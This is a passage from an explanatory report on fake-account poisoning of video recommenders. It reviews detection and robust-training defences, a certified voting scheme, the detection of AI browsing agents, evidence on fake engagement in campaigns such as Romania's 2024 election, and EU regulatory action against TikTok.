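| Bandwagon profiles | 0.08% | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| Earlier attack on matrix factorisation | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.31% |
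| Huang and colleagues' attack | 12.9% | 23.4% | 0.67% |

The detector worked well against the older attacks. Against the new one, it flagged about 122 of the 943 genuine users and caught 36 of the 47 fake ones, so more than three quarters of the accounts it flagged were genuine. When the attacker used only five fake accounts, it flagged about 119 genuine users and caught about three of the five.

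The detector reduced the damage. The attack raised the number of people with the target film on their lists from two to about 14 without the detector, and to about six with it. When fake accounts made up 1% of users or less, the hit ratio stayed near 0.3%. Part of the reduction came from removing genuine users who had rated the film, so it lost honest support too.

These error rates don't translate directly to a real platform. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack on examples of that attack's fake users, which a platform facing a new attack would not have. But a platform has registration details and social connections, which the researchers lacked. All five features also require star ratings, which viewing records don't contain. On the Last.fm data, which records only what people listened to, every feature would have been zero, so the researchers did not run the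 test there.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) points out that research on defences needs interaction data that includes fake users, which real services do not readily supply. Researchers therefore mostly test detectors on fake users that they or their colleagues invented. Attackers can also adapt their accounts once they learn what a detector looks for.

### When genuine viewers look like bots

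Even a good detector makes many mistakes when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It flags 95,000 fake accounts and 999,000 real people. For most of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.1% of genuine users.

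Group detection is also difficult because people often behave alike for innocent reasons. Pupils watch the film their teacher assigned, and children who leave autoplay on may see the same five cartoons in the same order because the recommender chose them. The music fans in the playlist experiment all inserted the same song, as bots would have.

The harm from flagging a real person's account as fake depends on what the platform does next. If it deletes the account, the person loses their history and subscriptions. If it only leaves the account's activity out of training, the person can keep using the account but no longer influences what others see. Leaving activity out is therefore a safer response to weak evidence, but it can still harm real users. If the detector flags a whole community that watches unusual things together, the recommender stops learning that community's taste, and its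 members get worse recommendations.

### Training a model to withstand shifts

Fake viewing does its damage by moving embeddings. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by moving the embeddings during training, in whatever direction hurts most, and teaching the model to predict well anyway. The platform minimises

L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

where θ and L are again the model's parameters and training error, and λ sets how much the second part counts. Δ is the shift that raises the error most, subject to a maximum size ε.

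In the earlier two-number example, a child's embedding was (0.9, 0.1) and the cartoon's was (1, 0), which gave a score of 0.9. If ε is 0.1 and only the child's embedding moves, the most harmful shift changes it to (0.8, 0.1) and lowers the score to 0.8. Training then adjusts the embeddings so that the cartoon would still rank well after such a shift. A fake account that causes a similar shift should change the child's list less. The platform can train this way without examples of attacks or a list of suspected accounts.

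The usual method applies the same ε to everybody. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, argue that people differ in how large a shift their embeddings can tolerate. They prove, for a simplified recommender with one item, that a larger shift helps more until it reaches a limit that depends on the user, and that users with longer embeddings have higher limits. Their method, PamaCF, therefore sets

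ε_u = ρ × σ((|x_u| − m) / m)

where |x_u| is the length of the user's embedding, m is the average length, ρ is a common maximum, and σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. A user whose embedding has average length gets half of ρ, and one whose embedding is twice as long gets 73% of it.

Tests of the PamaCF defence used matrix factorisation on records of visits to places (Gowalla), businesses on Yelp and news reading (MIND). They measured the hit ratio, which is how often very unpopular targets entered top-50 lists. Under an optimised attack on deep recommenders, PamaCF cut the hit ratio from 0.20% to 0.02% on Gowalla, but only from 0.22% to 0.14% on Yelp. Averaged over all the tests, the hit ratio was 45% lower with PamaCF than with the best competing defence.

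PamaCF also improved accuracy. Without an attack, the share of people's actual choices that appeared in their top 20 recommendations rose from 11.4% to 13.5% on Gowalla and from 3.8% to 4.2% on Yelp. Across all conditions, the average gain over the undefended model was 14%. In a trial with five users, recommendations improved as the shift grew, then became much worse once it passed each user's limit.

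In other experiments, the older method with a uniform ε reduced accuracy. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *LoRec* (2024), a transformer recommender placed the right news article in its top ten 11.3% of the time, and adversarial training reduced this to 10.3%. In the PamaCF experiments, however, the same older method slightly improved accuracy on news data with matrix factorisation. The effect seems to depend on the recommender and on how carefully engineers tune ε.

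It is less clear that adversarial training suits promotion attacks. It prepares a model for changes that raise the overall error, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that someone promoting one item usually isn't trying to raise it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, who belong to largely the same group, argue that every attack inevitably raises users' recommendation error. The dual-promotion experiments fit the first view better, since the target reached thousands of people while accuracy barely changed. PamaCF's experiments are still good evidence that its training can reduce promotion, but its proof is about accuracy. The uniform method sometimes made promotion attacks more effective, as on the news data, where it raised the hit ratio of a random-profile attack from 0.03% to 0.08%. Nobody appears to have tested whether either method stops small attacks that use a trigger item, which *IndirectAD*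 lists as future work.

### Defences for sequential and language-model recommenders

LoRec combines detection with training. It prompts a language model with each user's history as text, including item titles and categories, to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. A second model uses this assessment and the recommender's own embeddings of the history to give each user a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

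LoRec then lowers the training weight of users whose suspicion score is above average and raises everyone else's. It repeats this as training continues, so a genuine user who looked suspicious in one round can regain weight in later ones. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions about how the scores are distributed, genuine users gain weight on average and fake ones lose it.

LoRec was given examples of bandwagon profiles only, then tested against both bandwagon and other attacks. One of these, DP, uses a poisoned model's predictions to write fake histories, as Huang and colleagues' attack does. Fake accounts equalled 1% of users, and none of the five target items appeared in any top-50 list before the attack. The table shows the share of genuine users whose top-50 list included a given target.

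| Data | Attack | No defence | Uniform adversarial training | Earlier detector (GraphRfi) | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon games | Bandwagon | 0.90% | 0.76% | 0.90% | 0.11% |
| Amazon games | DP | 0.46% | 0.45% | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| Amazon arts | Bandwagon | 4.08% | 3.76% | 3.54% | 0.44% |
| Amazon arts | DP | 1.98% | 1.94% | 1.81% | 0.44% |
| News (MIND) | Bandwagon | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.01% |
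| News (MIND) | DP | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.12% | Under 0.01% |

On the arts data, which has 71,364 users, the bandwagon attack put each target on about 2,900 lists without a defence and about 310 with LoRec. GraphRfi, which had the same examples to learn from, relies on fake users behaving unpredictably, but the DP attack gives them predictable histories. LoRec's success against DP is good evidence that it can detect some attacks it has no examples of, but the researchers did not test an attacker who knew about LoRec and designed histories to evade it.

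LoRec left accuracy on the news data almost unchanged, at 11.3%. However, some users score above the average even when there are no fake accounts. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the users given less weight share a taste.

Other new defences protect recommenders that are themselves language models, and most address threats other than fake accounts. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes a way to clean a user's history before it reaches the model. The method checks which items normally occur together, deletes or replaces those that don't fit, and combines several predictions. It is suited to stopping attacks that insert items into a real person's history. It would probably do less against false co-visitations, because enough of them make the anchor and the target look like a normal pair.

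*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes a language model that scans items' text for signs of tampering and drops suspicious items before they reach the recommender. This could catch an altered title, but not fake viewing that promotes an item without changing its text.

Another obstacle is that using language models directly to clean data takes a great deal of computing, as *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of more than 200 studies. Some systems therefore start with a conventional filter that needs little computing and send only the difficult cases to the language model, or use a language model once to find rules that ordinary software can apply.

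### Proving a limit on the damage

All of these defences have passed tests against particular attacks, and a new attack may get past them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, instead offer a guarantee that holds whatever the fake users do, provided that there are not too many of them. PORE works with any recommender:

1. Pick a random subset of users and train a recommender on their records alone.
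2. Let that recommender vote for one item for each user in the subset.
3. Repeat this many times with new random subsets.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

On the small MovieLens set, the researchers trained 100,000 recommenders, each on a subset of 200 users. Each user was in about 21% of the subsets and so received about 21,000 votes.

A small subset of users is likely to contain no fake accounts. If an attacker adds one fake account to the 943 genuine users, 79% of subsets don't contain it. With five fake accounts, 30% of subsets contain none of them. On the larger MovieLens set, with 6,040 users and subsets of 500, about 42% of subsets would contain none of ten fake accounts.

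Recommenders trained on clean subsets vote as they would have without the attack. PORE assumes the worst about the others, namely that the attacker controls every vote they cast. The guarantee is then a matter of counting whether those votes could overturn the result. If Γ is a user's original list of N items and Γ′ is the list after an attack by at most e fake users, PORE guarantees that

|Γ ∩ Γ′| ≥ r

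which means that at least r of the original N items remain. The value of r depends on the user and falls as e rises.

Suppose the clean recommenders cast 1,000 votes for one viewer. The ten videos on the list have 150, 130, 110, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 votes, and no other video has more than five. The fake users add 100 votes, all under the attacker's control. To push two videos off the list, two videos from outside it must each beat the one with 40 votes, which takes 36 extra votes each, or 72 in total. To push off three, three outside videos must each beat the one with 50 votes, which takes 46 extra votes each, or 138 in total. The attacker has only 100, so at least eight of the original ten remain, and r is 8.

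The real calculation also allows for sampling error, because nobody can train a recommender on every possible subset. The researchers estimate each item's share of the votes from the 100,000 recommenders they trained, and leave a margin large enough that, with 99.9% confidence, r is not too high for any user.

Without an attack, accuracy changed little. On the small MovieLens set, users had rated 33.3% of the films recommended to them, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender that compares films. On the larger set, the figure fell from 27.0% to 26.3%. With a different base recommender, it rose from 32.4% to 36.3%.

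Larger subsets give a stronger guarantee against one or two fake users, but the guarantee weakens faster as the number of fake users grows, because more subsets contain a fake. If nearly half of all users are fake, r can fall to zero. PORE also needs clean data to calculate r, and a platform's records may already include fake accounts. Training the recommenders takes a lot of computation, so the researchers reduced their number from 100,000 to 1,000 for a set of ten million ratings.

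The guarantee is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because it allows each fake user to rate every film. On the small MovieLens set, that would add 1,682 ratings per account, equivalent to 1.7% of all the genuine ratings. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting ratings per user could lead to a better guarantee, so a cap on each account's activity would complement PORE.

### Why one free place is enough

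PORE protects against attacks that try to spoil recommendations in general. It doesn't rule out promotion, because a promoted video needs only one place on the list. In the example, a target that starts with no votes needs 31 to overtake the video in tenth place, and the attacker has 100. The viewer keeps nine of the ten original videos, one more than the guaranteed eight, but still sees the target. If the same happened to every viewer, r could be 9 for all of them while the target's hit ratio was 100%.

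Promotion is also the most efficient use of the attacker's votes, because they can all go to one video. Replacing a whole list means dividing them among ten videos from outside it.

Only a guarantee covering all ten places would keep out a target that was not already on the list. PORE can provide this in principle. If the fake users in the example added only 20 votes, no video outside the list could overtake the tenth. But the tenth and eleventh videos will often have similar numbers of votes, so a few fake votes could decide which one is recommended. Jia and colleagues leave promotion to future work, which they say would need to prove an upper limit on how many genuine users could see the target.

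### AI agents that browse like people

Bot detectors have long relied on signs that a script is operating the browser. AI browsing agents use ordinary browsers, read each page and decide what to do next. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) argues that this makes them a different problem from conventional bots, which often follow a fixed routine.

So far, AI agents have been easy to recognise in experiments. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website, and compared them with 56 students who did the same tasks. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell the agents from the students, and from one another, scored 0.999 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only browser and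 device properties scored 0.82.

Cloudflare, a widely used service that protects websites from unwanted traffic, did much worse in the same study. It detected only one of the seven agents, even though agents leave clear traces.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two features of mouse behaviour were enough to detect every agent, and at least 99% of the visitors flagged as agents were agents. This held even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements. The signal came from the automation software that operates the browser, not from how the agent makes decisions, so a more capable agent running on the same software would still be detectable.

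These results may not carry over to fake viewing. Watching a feed of short videos involves hardly any typing or pointing, and none of the *FP-Agent* tasks included such viewing. The agents were ordinary products, not tools built to deceive a video platform. The researchers also warn that future agents may behave more like people.

AI is more likely to weaken detectors that judge an account by what it watches. A language model can easily invent a plausible viewing history for an imaginary parent of small children, and Nguyen and colleagues have already used agents to coordinate fake profiles. No one appears to have measured how much harder such accounts are to detect on a live video service. Some of the platforms' own work on AI accounts concerns posting rather than viewing. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that TikTok will test detection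 for accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. Such detection would miss accounts that only watch videos, because they post nothing.

Recognising an agent doesn't prove that it is fraudulent either. A parent might ask an assistant to find a cartoon, and the assistant would then be clicking on a real person's behalf. A platform could let such agents browse but leave their activity out of the training data.

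### Defences that don't need to recognise a machine

Several defences work the same way whether a person or a machine runs the account. A cap on each account's influence applies to every account. Adversarial training doesn't classify users, and PORE assumes only that the number of dishonest users is limited. The robust ranking methods of Golrezaei and colleagues and of Ghaffari and colleagues limit the effect of false clicks without identifying who made them. Showing view counts only as ranges makes planning harder for any attacker. LoRec, however, depends on estimating which histories look fraudulent.

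Caps and PORE still work only if accounts are scarce. If AI makes it cheap to open and run a thousand accounts, limiting each one achieves little, and a guarantee that covers ten fake users doesn't apply.

These defences also can't distinguish a small group of coordinated fake accounts from a small group of real users who share a taste. PORE limits the influence of sixty dedicated fans as much as that of sixty bots. If only five of the 943 MovieLens users love a certain kind of film, a random subset of 200 contains about one of them on average, and a recommender trained on that subset is unlikely to learn what the five have in common. Average accuracy could be just as high even if those five people got worse recommendations.

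## Use on real platforms and the harm it does

Most defences cost genuine users something, so how much protection is worth having depends on how much harm fake viewing does. The argument that it does serious harm has four premises:

1. Fake engagement, such as views and likes from fake accounts, is common on large platforms.
2. Some of it enters the data from which recommenders learn.
3. The recommenders then show genuine people different videos.
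4. Those videos harm people more than whatever they would have seen otherwise.

All four have to hold for the same fake engagement. A platform could have millions of fake likes but discard them before training, or fake accounts could promote a video to people who would have found it anyway.

### How common fake engagement is

TikTok removed more than 143.8 million fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to ITWeb. It took action on 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. In the second quarter, its US service alone removed 14 million, according to Hutchinson. TikTok also said it was removing more fake likes and followers in late 2025, according to ICT Frame's *TikTok Digital Safety Nepal*.

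These totals reflect TikTok's enforcement more than the size of the problem. The total fell by 40% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That could mean people opened fewer fake accounts, TikTok blocked more at registration, or TikTok missed more.

Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news article *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, points out that people run some fake accounts by hand, so the totals include more than bots. A few carefully run accounts can matter more than millions of crude ones. TikTok described one covert network in Kazakhstan whose six accounts had almost 493,000 followers. TikTok's reports give the number of accounts and followers in such networks, but not how many people saw their posts or how long the networks went undetected.

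Researchers at a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga tested seven platforms by buying fake engagement for 126 non-political posts between September and November 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. The table shows how much the platforms removed.

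| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place. TikTok removed fake activity from posts the researchers reported, but similar activity remained on posts they did not report.

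The engagement was cheap, though its exact price is unclear because the researchers give €252 as the cost of both these purchases and a separate test with advertisements. A fake account cost between 1 and 12 euro cents on every platform except VKontakte, where it cost 72 cents. At these prices, limiting each account's influence offers little protection because attackers can buy more accounts.

This is strong evidence that fake engagement is common. Most of what commercial bots promote is still non-political, such as cryptocurrency scams and products, although the political share is growing. The researchers bought ordinary likes, comments, shares and views rather than viewing in a chosen order, so their test does not establish whether anybody sells the more elaborate poisoning that laboratory experiments describe.

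In the test with advertisements, campaigns run from purchased fake accounts received 206,234 views for €130. Advertising systems also let the buyer choose an audience, so an attacker who can get a deceptive advertisement approved may not need to manipulate a recommender.

### From the public count to the training data

The numbers of removed accounts and fake likes that remain can't show how much fake behaviour recommenders learn from, because a platform's training data can differ from its public counts.

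The 2017 co-visitation tests on live platforms are still the most direct evidence that recommenders can learn from fake viewing. More recent evidence comes from audits, in which researchers run automated accounts to see what a recommender shows those accounts.

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that uses TikTok's "For You" feed on a phone. It classifies each video's subject and mood, then likes the video or skips it. The program learns by trial and error which actions bring it closer to a chosen kind of content. Each video gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely it matches the subject and one for how negative it is, and the program's reward is

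1 − d / √2

where d is the distance between the video's scores and the goal. If the goal is a negative video about mental health, with scores of (1, 1), a video that scores (0.8, 0.6) earns a reward of 0.68. In one experiment, the program got TikTok to show it twice as much negative mental health content as in a control run.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated browsers, each of which watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece. Each browser's videos all came from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. Afterwards, the first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of the very-left browsers and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones.

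Both services therefore treated automated behaviour as evidence of taste, but the researchers measured only what the automated accounts saw. A platform can use an account's behaviour to choose what that account sees and still exclude that behaviour from the data that trains the shared model. The YouTube browsers watched almost ten million videos in the first phase of the audit, and nobody tested whether this changed recommendations for anyone else.

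Some fake engagement probably gets into training data, since the platforms in the Riga test missed so much of it. People outside the companies don't know how much gets in or how much weight the recommenders give it.

### Fake views with few viewers

In September 2026, a Russian-linked bot network known as Matryoshka began posting fabricated videos of celebrities to influence the US midterm elections. This is the most recent prominent campaign, and there is good evidence that it involved fake views but weak evidence that the videos reached people. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of the videos, which carried CNN's logo and urged people not to vote for Democrats. The information came from Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots.

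Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg report that the operators were using "an army of bots to inflate view counts" on X. The real audience seems to have been far smaller than the counts suggested. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, collects the competing estimates. Antibot4Navalny found that view counts jumped to about 200,000 within an hour of posting and then levelled off. Mother Jones reported that one post had probably reached only a few thousand X users.

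If X's recommender had treated these views as genuine interest, it should have shown the posts to many more people, and the view counts should have kept rising. At the lowest rate in the earlier completion example, 200,000 fake views would have led to more than 460,000 genuine showings. The plateau suggests that X's recommender gave these views little or no weight, or that it showed the posts to some people and stopped when they weren't interested.

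A similar campaign before the 2024 US election also reached few people. A Chinese bot network was spreading Russian videos about supposed election fraud, according to DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024). None of the videos had passed 7,000 views when the researchers wrote. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts, which rarely happens when interest is genuine. Accounts that reposted the videos also routinely promoted cryptocurrency.

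These two campaigns are evidence that fake engagement is common, but also evidence against the idea that it changes what people see. They are not a fair sample, because researchers find clumsy campaigns most easily. Successful poisoning would bring in real viewers, so from outside it might look like ordinary popularity.

That possibility is a reason to want better data, but it isn't evidence that hidden campaigns have succeeded. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) warned that researchers are losing access to platform data, which makes claims about bot activity harder to check. DiResta examined one such claim, that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, and found that the evidence did not support it.

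### Propaganda that needed no fake viewers

Recommenders can spread propaganda without any fake viewing. Kulchynsky, Pastukh and colleagues studied this for Texty, a Ukrainian data journalism outlet, in *The Piggyback Trick* (2023). In the summer of 2023, 205 Ukrainians installed an application that recorded what they watched on YouTube and what YouTube recommended to them.

One participant with pro-Russian tastes watched 153 videos in Russian and 15 in Ukrainian during the study. YouTube offered this person more material of the same kind, including conspiracy theories. The journalists attribute this partly to collaborative filtering.

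The participants' own histories also had a strong influence. Another participant, who often watched political videos, played a single song on a blogger's channel. Of the 48 videos YouTube recommended next, one was in its music category, and the others were about politics and the war.

On 11 August 2023, YouTube deleted two channels belonging to Scott Ritter, an American commentator with pro-Russian views, but it kept recommending interviews with him on other channels. The journalists also found videos in the wrong category. One featuring a Russian propagandist was listed under "Film & Animation", so YouTube might recommend it to people who like films.

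The Texty study is evidence that recommendations based on other people's viewing can bring propaganda to real users. An attacker who got false viewing into the data could exploit the same process. But the study didn't identify any fake viewing, so it isn't evidence that fake engagement is common or that recommenders learn from it. It also makes the harm from an attack harder to prove, because the participant with pro-Russian tastes received propaganda without an attack.

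### Romania's annulled election

Romania's presidential election is the case people cite most often as proof of serious harm. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been a fringe candidate, won the first round on 24 November 2024. On 6 December, the constitutional court annulled the result, relying partly on intelligence reports that Russian influence operations had promoted him on social media.

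*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes several kinds of promotion, only some of which could have involved poisoning. The European Commission decided to investigate whether networks of fake or automated accounts had exploited TikTok's recommender. *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026), a report by Romania's national news agency, AGERPRES, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who recalled in October 2026 that Romania had sent the Commission documents about huge disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bots had amplified. If bots watched or liked Georgescu's videos, they may have poisoned the recommender, but amplification can also mean posting copies or adding comments.

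Paid influencers also promoted Georgescu, despite TikTok's ban on political advertising. As explained earlier, such payments add no false viewing to the data.

The campaign's organisers also used the messaging service Telegram to send material to thousands of volunteers, with instructions to adapt it before posting. Albert notes that such coordination is not necessarily illegal. It resembles the fan campaigns discussed earlier.

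Finally, many Romanians may simply have liked the videos. A recommender working as intended would show more of a candidate whose videos people watched to the end and shared.

The campaigning organisation Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over the rival candidate Elena Lasconi. The test doesn't establish the cause, because bots, paid influencers, volunteers and enthusiastic viewers could all have produced the same feed. Albert calls it an open question how much of the difference came from malign actors.

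TikTok said in December 2024 that its work on the election had included disrupting several small covert networks. In an April 2025 report, it listed six covert networks aimed at Romanians that it had removed during 2024, according to AGERPRES. Small networks could still have had a large effect if genuine viewers took up what they promoted, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

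Albert reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, declined to give an opinion on the company's handling of these risks because it lacked documents explaining the standards the Commission was applying in its investigations.

The Romanian case is evidence that fake engagement occurs in important campaigns. No public evidence proves that this engagement entered the training data and changed people's feeds. Its effect on votes is even less certain, because nobody can observe the same election without it.

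The suspicion of manipulation did serious harm by itself, because it contributed to a court's decision to cancel a national vote. An attack, or a convincing appearance of one, can damage an election even if it persuades hardly anyone. Part of that damage came from the response. In an open letter, 21 Romanian civil society organisations criticised TikTok, the Commission and Romania's regulator for failing to act proactively or openly. They also said that haphazard official attempts to restrict online speech had eroded public trust in the rule of law.

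### What people would have seen anyway

To measure the harm from an attack, researchers would need to compare people's exposure to a video with what it would have been without the attack. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 children come across a disturbing video in an ordinary week, and 80 do during an attack. If 50 of those 80 would have seen one anyway, the attack accounts for the other 30, and stopping every fake account would protect only those 30.

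Some children come across disturbing videos through ordinary recommendations. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021) examines videos that appear to be for small children but contain disturbing material. The thesis simulated a child who starts with a harmless video and then picks recommended videos at random. It concluded that young children were likely to encounter disturbing videos this way, and that YouTube's countermeasures did not detect them in time.

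The simulation is evidence that recommendations can lead from harmless cartoons to disturbing material, as in the running example. It didn't trace who had watched the videos before, so it isn't evidence of poisoning. It also doesn't measure how often this happens to real children, who choose videos by their pictures and characters and may stop watching or call a parent.

Audits of political recommendations have found weaker effects than critics of YouTube often claim. Haroon and colleagues had automated browsers start from a political video and follow a chain of "up next" recommendations. The videos became only slightly more extreme along the chain. YouTube also recommended some videos from other political positions, even to the most partisan browsers. The first homepage video was left-leaning for 77% of very-left browsers and right-leaning for 81.7% of very-right ones, so about a fifth of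 each group got something else.

The same audit also found that the share of recommendations from channels the researchers classed as problematic grew along the chain, most of all for very-right browsers. That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet more than 36% of all browsers encountered such a channel, as did up to 40% of the very-right ones. So many browsers can encounter one because each gets many recommendations. If each recommendation has an independent 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, about 36% of viewers will encounter at least one such channel within 22 recommendations.

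How worrying this is depends on the channels. The researchers' lists included conspiracy theorists and white nationalists, but also the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators known for criticising progressive opinion. An encounter meant only that YouTube recommended a video from one of these channels, not that the video persuaded anyone.

Earlier studies also disagreed, partly because they used different methods. Haroon and colleagues explain that some researchers used automated accounts with no viewing history, which can't show what YouTube recommends to a regular viewer. Others used real people's viewing records, which can't easily separate the recommender's influence from people's own choices. One such study found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations drove attention to radical material. Automated browsers with a viewing history avoid both problems, but they follow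 recommendations mechanically, while a real person can ignore them.

Papadamou's thesis also had mixed results. Papadamou studied videos linked to "incels", an online community with many misogynistic members, and concluded that platforms may help steer people towards extreme content. But pseudoscientific videos were more common in YouTube's search results than on its homepage or among the videos it suggested next, so the recommender was not the main source of exposure to them.

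These audits weaken the claim that YouTube's recommender pushes most people towards extremes by itself, but they don't make poisoning less dangerous. If a recommender rarely shows extremist videos, an attack that promoted one would add more exposure than it would on a service already full of them.

### Displaced creators and lost trust

Fake promotion can harm other creators even if it harms no viewers, because the promoted video takes another video's place. On YouTube, those creators also lose money, because the platform shares its advertising income with them. In the Texty study, most participants watched up to 15% of the videos that YouTube recommended. If that is typical, other creators lose up to about 15,000 views when a fake promotion takes one place on each of 100,000 recommendation lists.

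Many channels would probably share those losses, as many artists did in the playlist experiment. An attack aimed at one competitor could harm that competitor more. Evidence of actual losses on a live platform is scarce, because creators whose views drop can't see which videos replaced theirs or why.

Efforts to protect viewers can also harm creators. TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 for breaking its rules and reinstated about 6.3 million after appeals, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). These figures don't measure action against fake viewing, but they show that even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a platform of that size.

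The evidence on lost trust is mostly indirect. When researchers inverted the download counts in the online music market described earlier, people downloaded fewer songs overall. The experiment didn't measure what people thought of the market, but they may have stopped relying on the counts after finding that highly ranked songs were poor. A recommender that keeps offering people worthless videos could lose their trust in the same way.

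### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to manage the risks their services create. Under Article 34, they must assess these risks at least once a year, including harm to elections, to children, and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how each risk is affected by their recommender systems and by deliberate manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service".

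Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These measures can include changing the recommender. Together, the two articles cover an attacker's fake accounts and a recommender that does harm without an attacker.

A regulator can therefore act on less evidence than the four-premise argument requires. It can find a breach if the platform failed to assess the risk properly or took inadequate measures against it, without proving that fake viewing changed an election result. But a platform that took reasonable precautions doesn't break these articles merely because an attack succeeds.

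The Act's strictest duties also don't apply to every service involved in a campaign. Albert notes that Telegram was used to help coordinate the Romanian volunteers but, as of December 2024, did not count as a very large platform.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election on 17 December 2024. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two main subjects: the recommender, especially its exposure to coordinated or automated manipulation, and TikTok's policies on political advertising. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt properly with regional and linguistic aspects of the election. It can require documents, carry out inspections, accept commitments from TikTok or find a breach, and the Act sets no deadline for ending the proceedings.

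The case was still open in October 2026. According to AGERPRES, Regnier said then that evidence was also coming from other European elections and that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Between February and November 2026, the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design, children's accounts and harmful repetition, but none on the Romanian election.

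### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The most recent of these findings, on 6 November 2026, concerns harm that can occur without an attacker. The European Commission accused TikTok of letting its "For You" feed draw people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The more someone interacts with such videos, the more of them the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission considers this especially harmful to children and vulnerable adults.

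Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes how investigators built the case. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. In their view, hundreds of dieting videos in a row can do harm, even if a single one does not.

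The investigators also concluded that TikTok's safeguards did not work. Its methods for varying the feed were ineffective, and refreshing the feed helped only briefly. Tapping "not interested" eventually stopped working.

The alleged fault is in TikTok's design, since the viewing signals can be genuine. Someone who feels low may watch a sad video to the end, and the recommender correctly records this and offers another. Removing every fake account would not stop this loop. Le and colleagues' experiment shows how automated likes can produce a similar feed for one account, but the Commission's case doesn't depend on anyone manipulating other people's feeds.

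TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the company can examine and challenge the Commission's evidence before any final decision. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

It is hardest to prove how much harm the repetition causes, because people who already feel low may choose more sad videos. A control group inside TikTok could help answer this. Bloomberg reported that an internal review found TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin writes that the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't establish what the videos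 caused, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing its members with other users could show what difference the changes made.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want, instead of implicit signals such as how long they watch. A related proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children.

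These changes might also make poisoning harder, since strangers' viewing could count for less in each person's feed. They wouldn't prevent it, because when a child asks for cartoons, the platform still has to choose among many, and fake viewing could influence that choice.

### Rules in the United States

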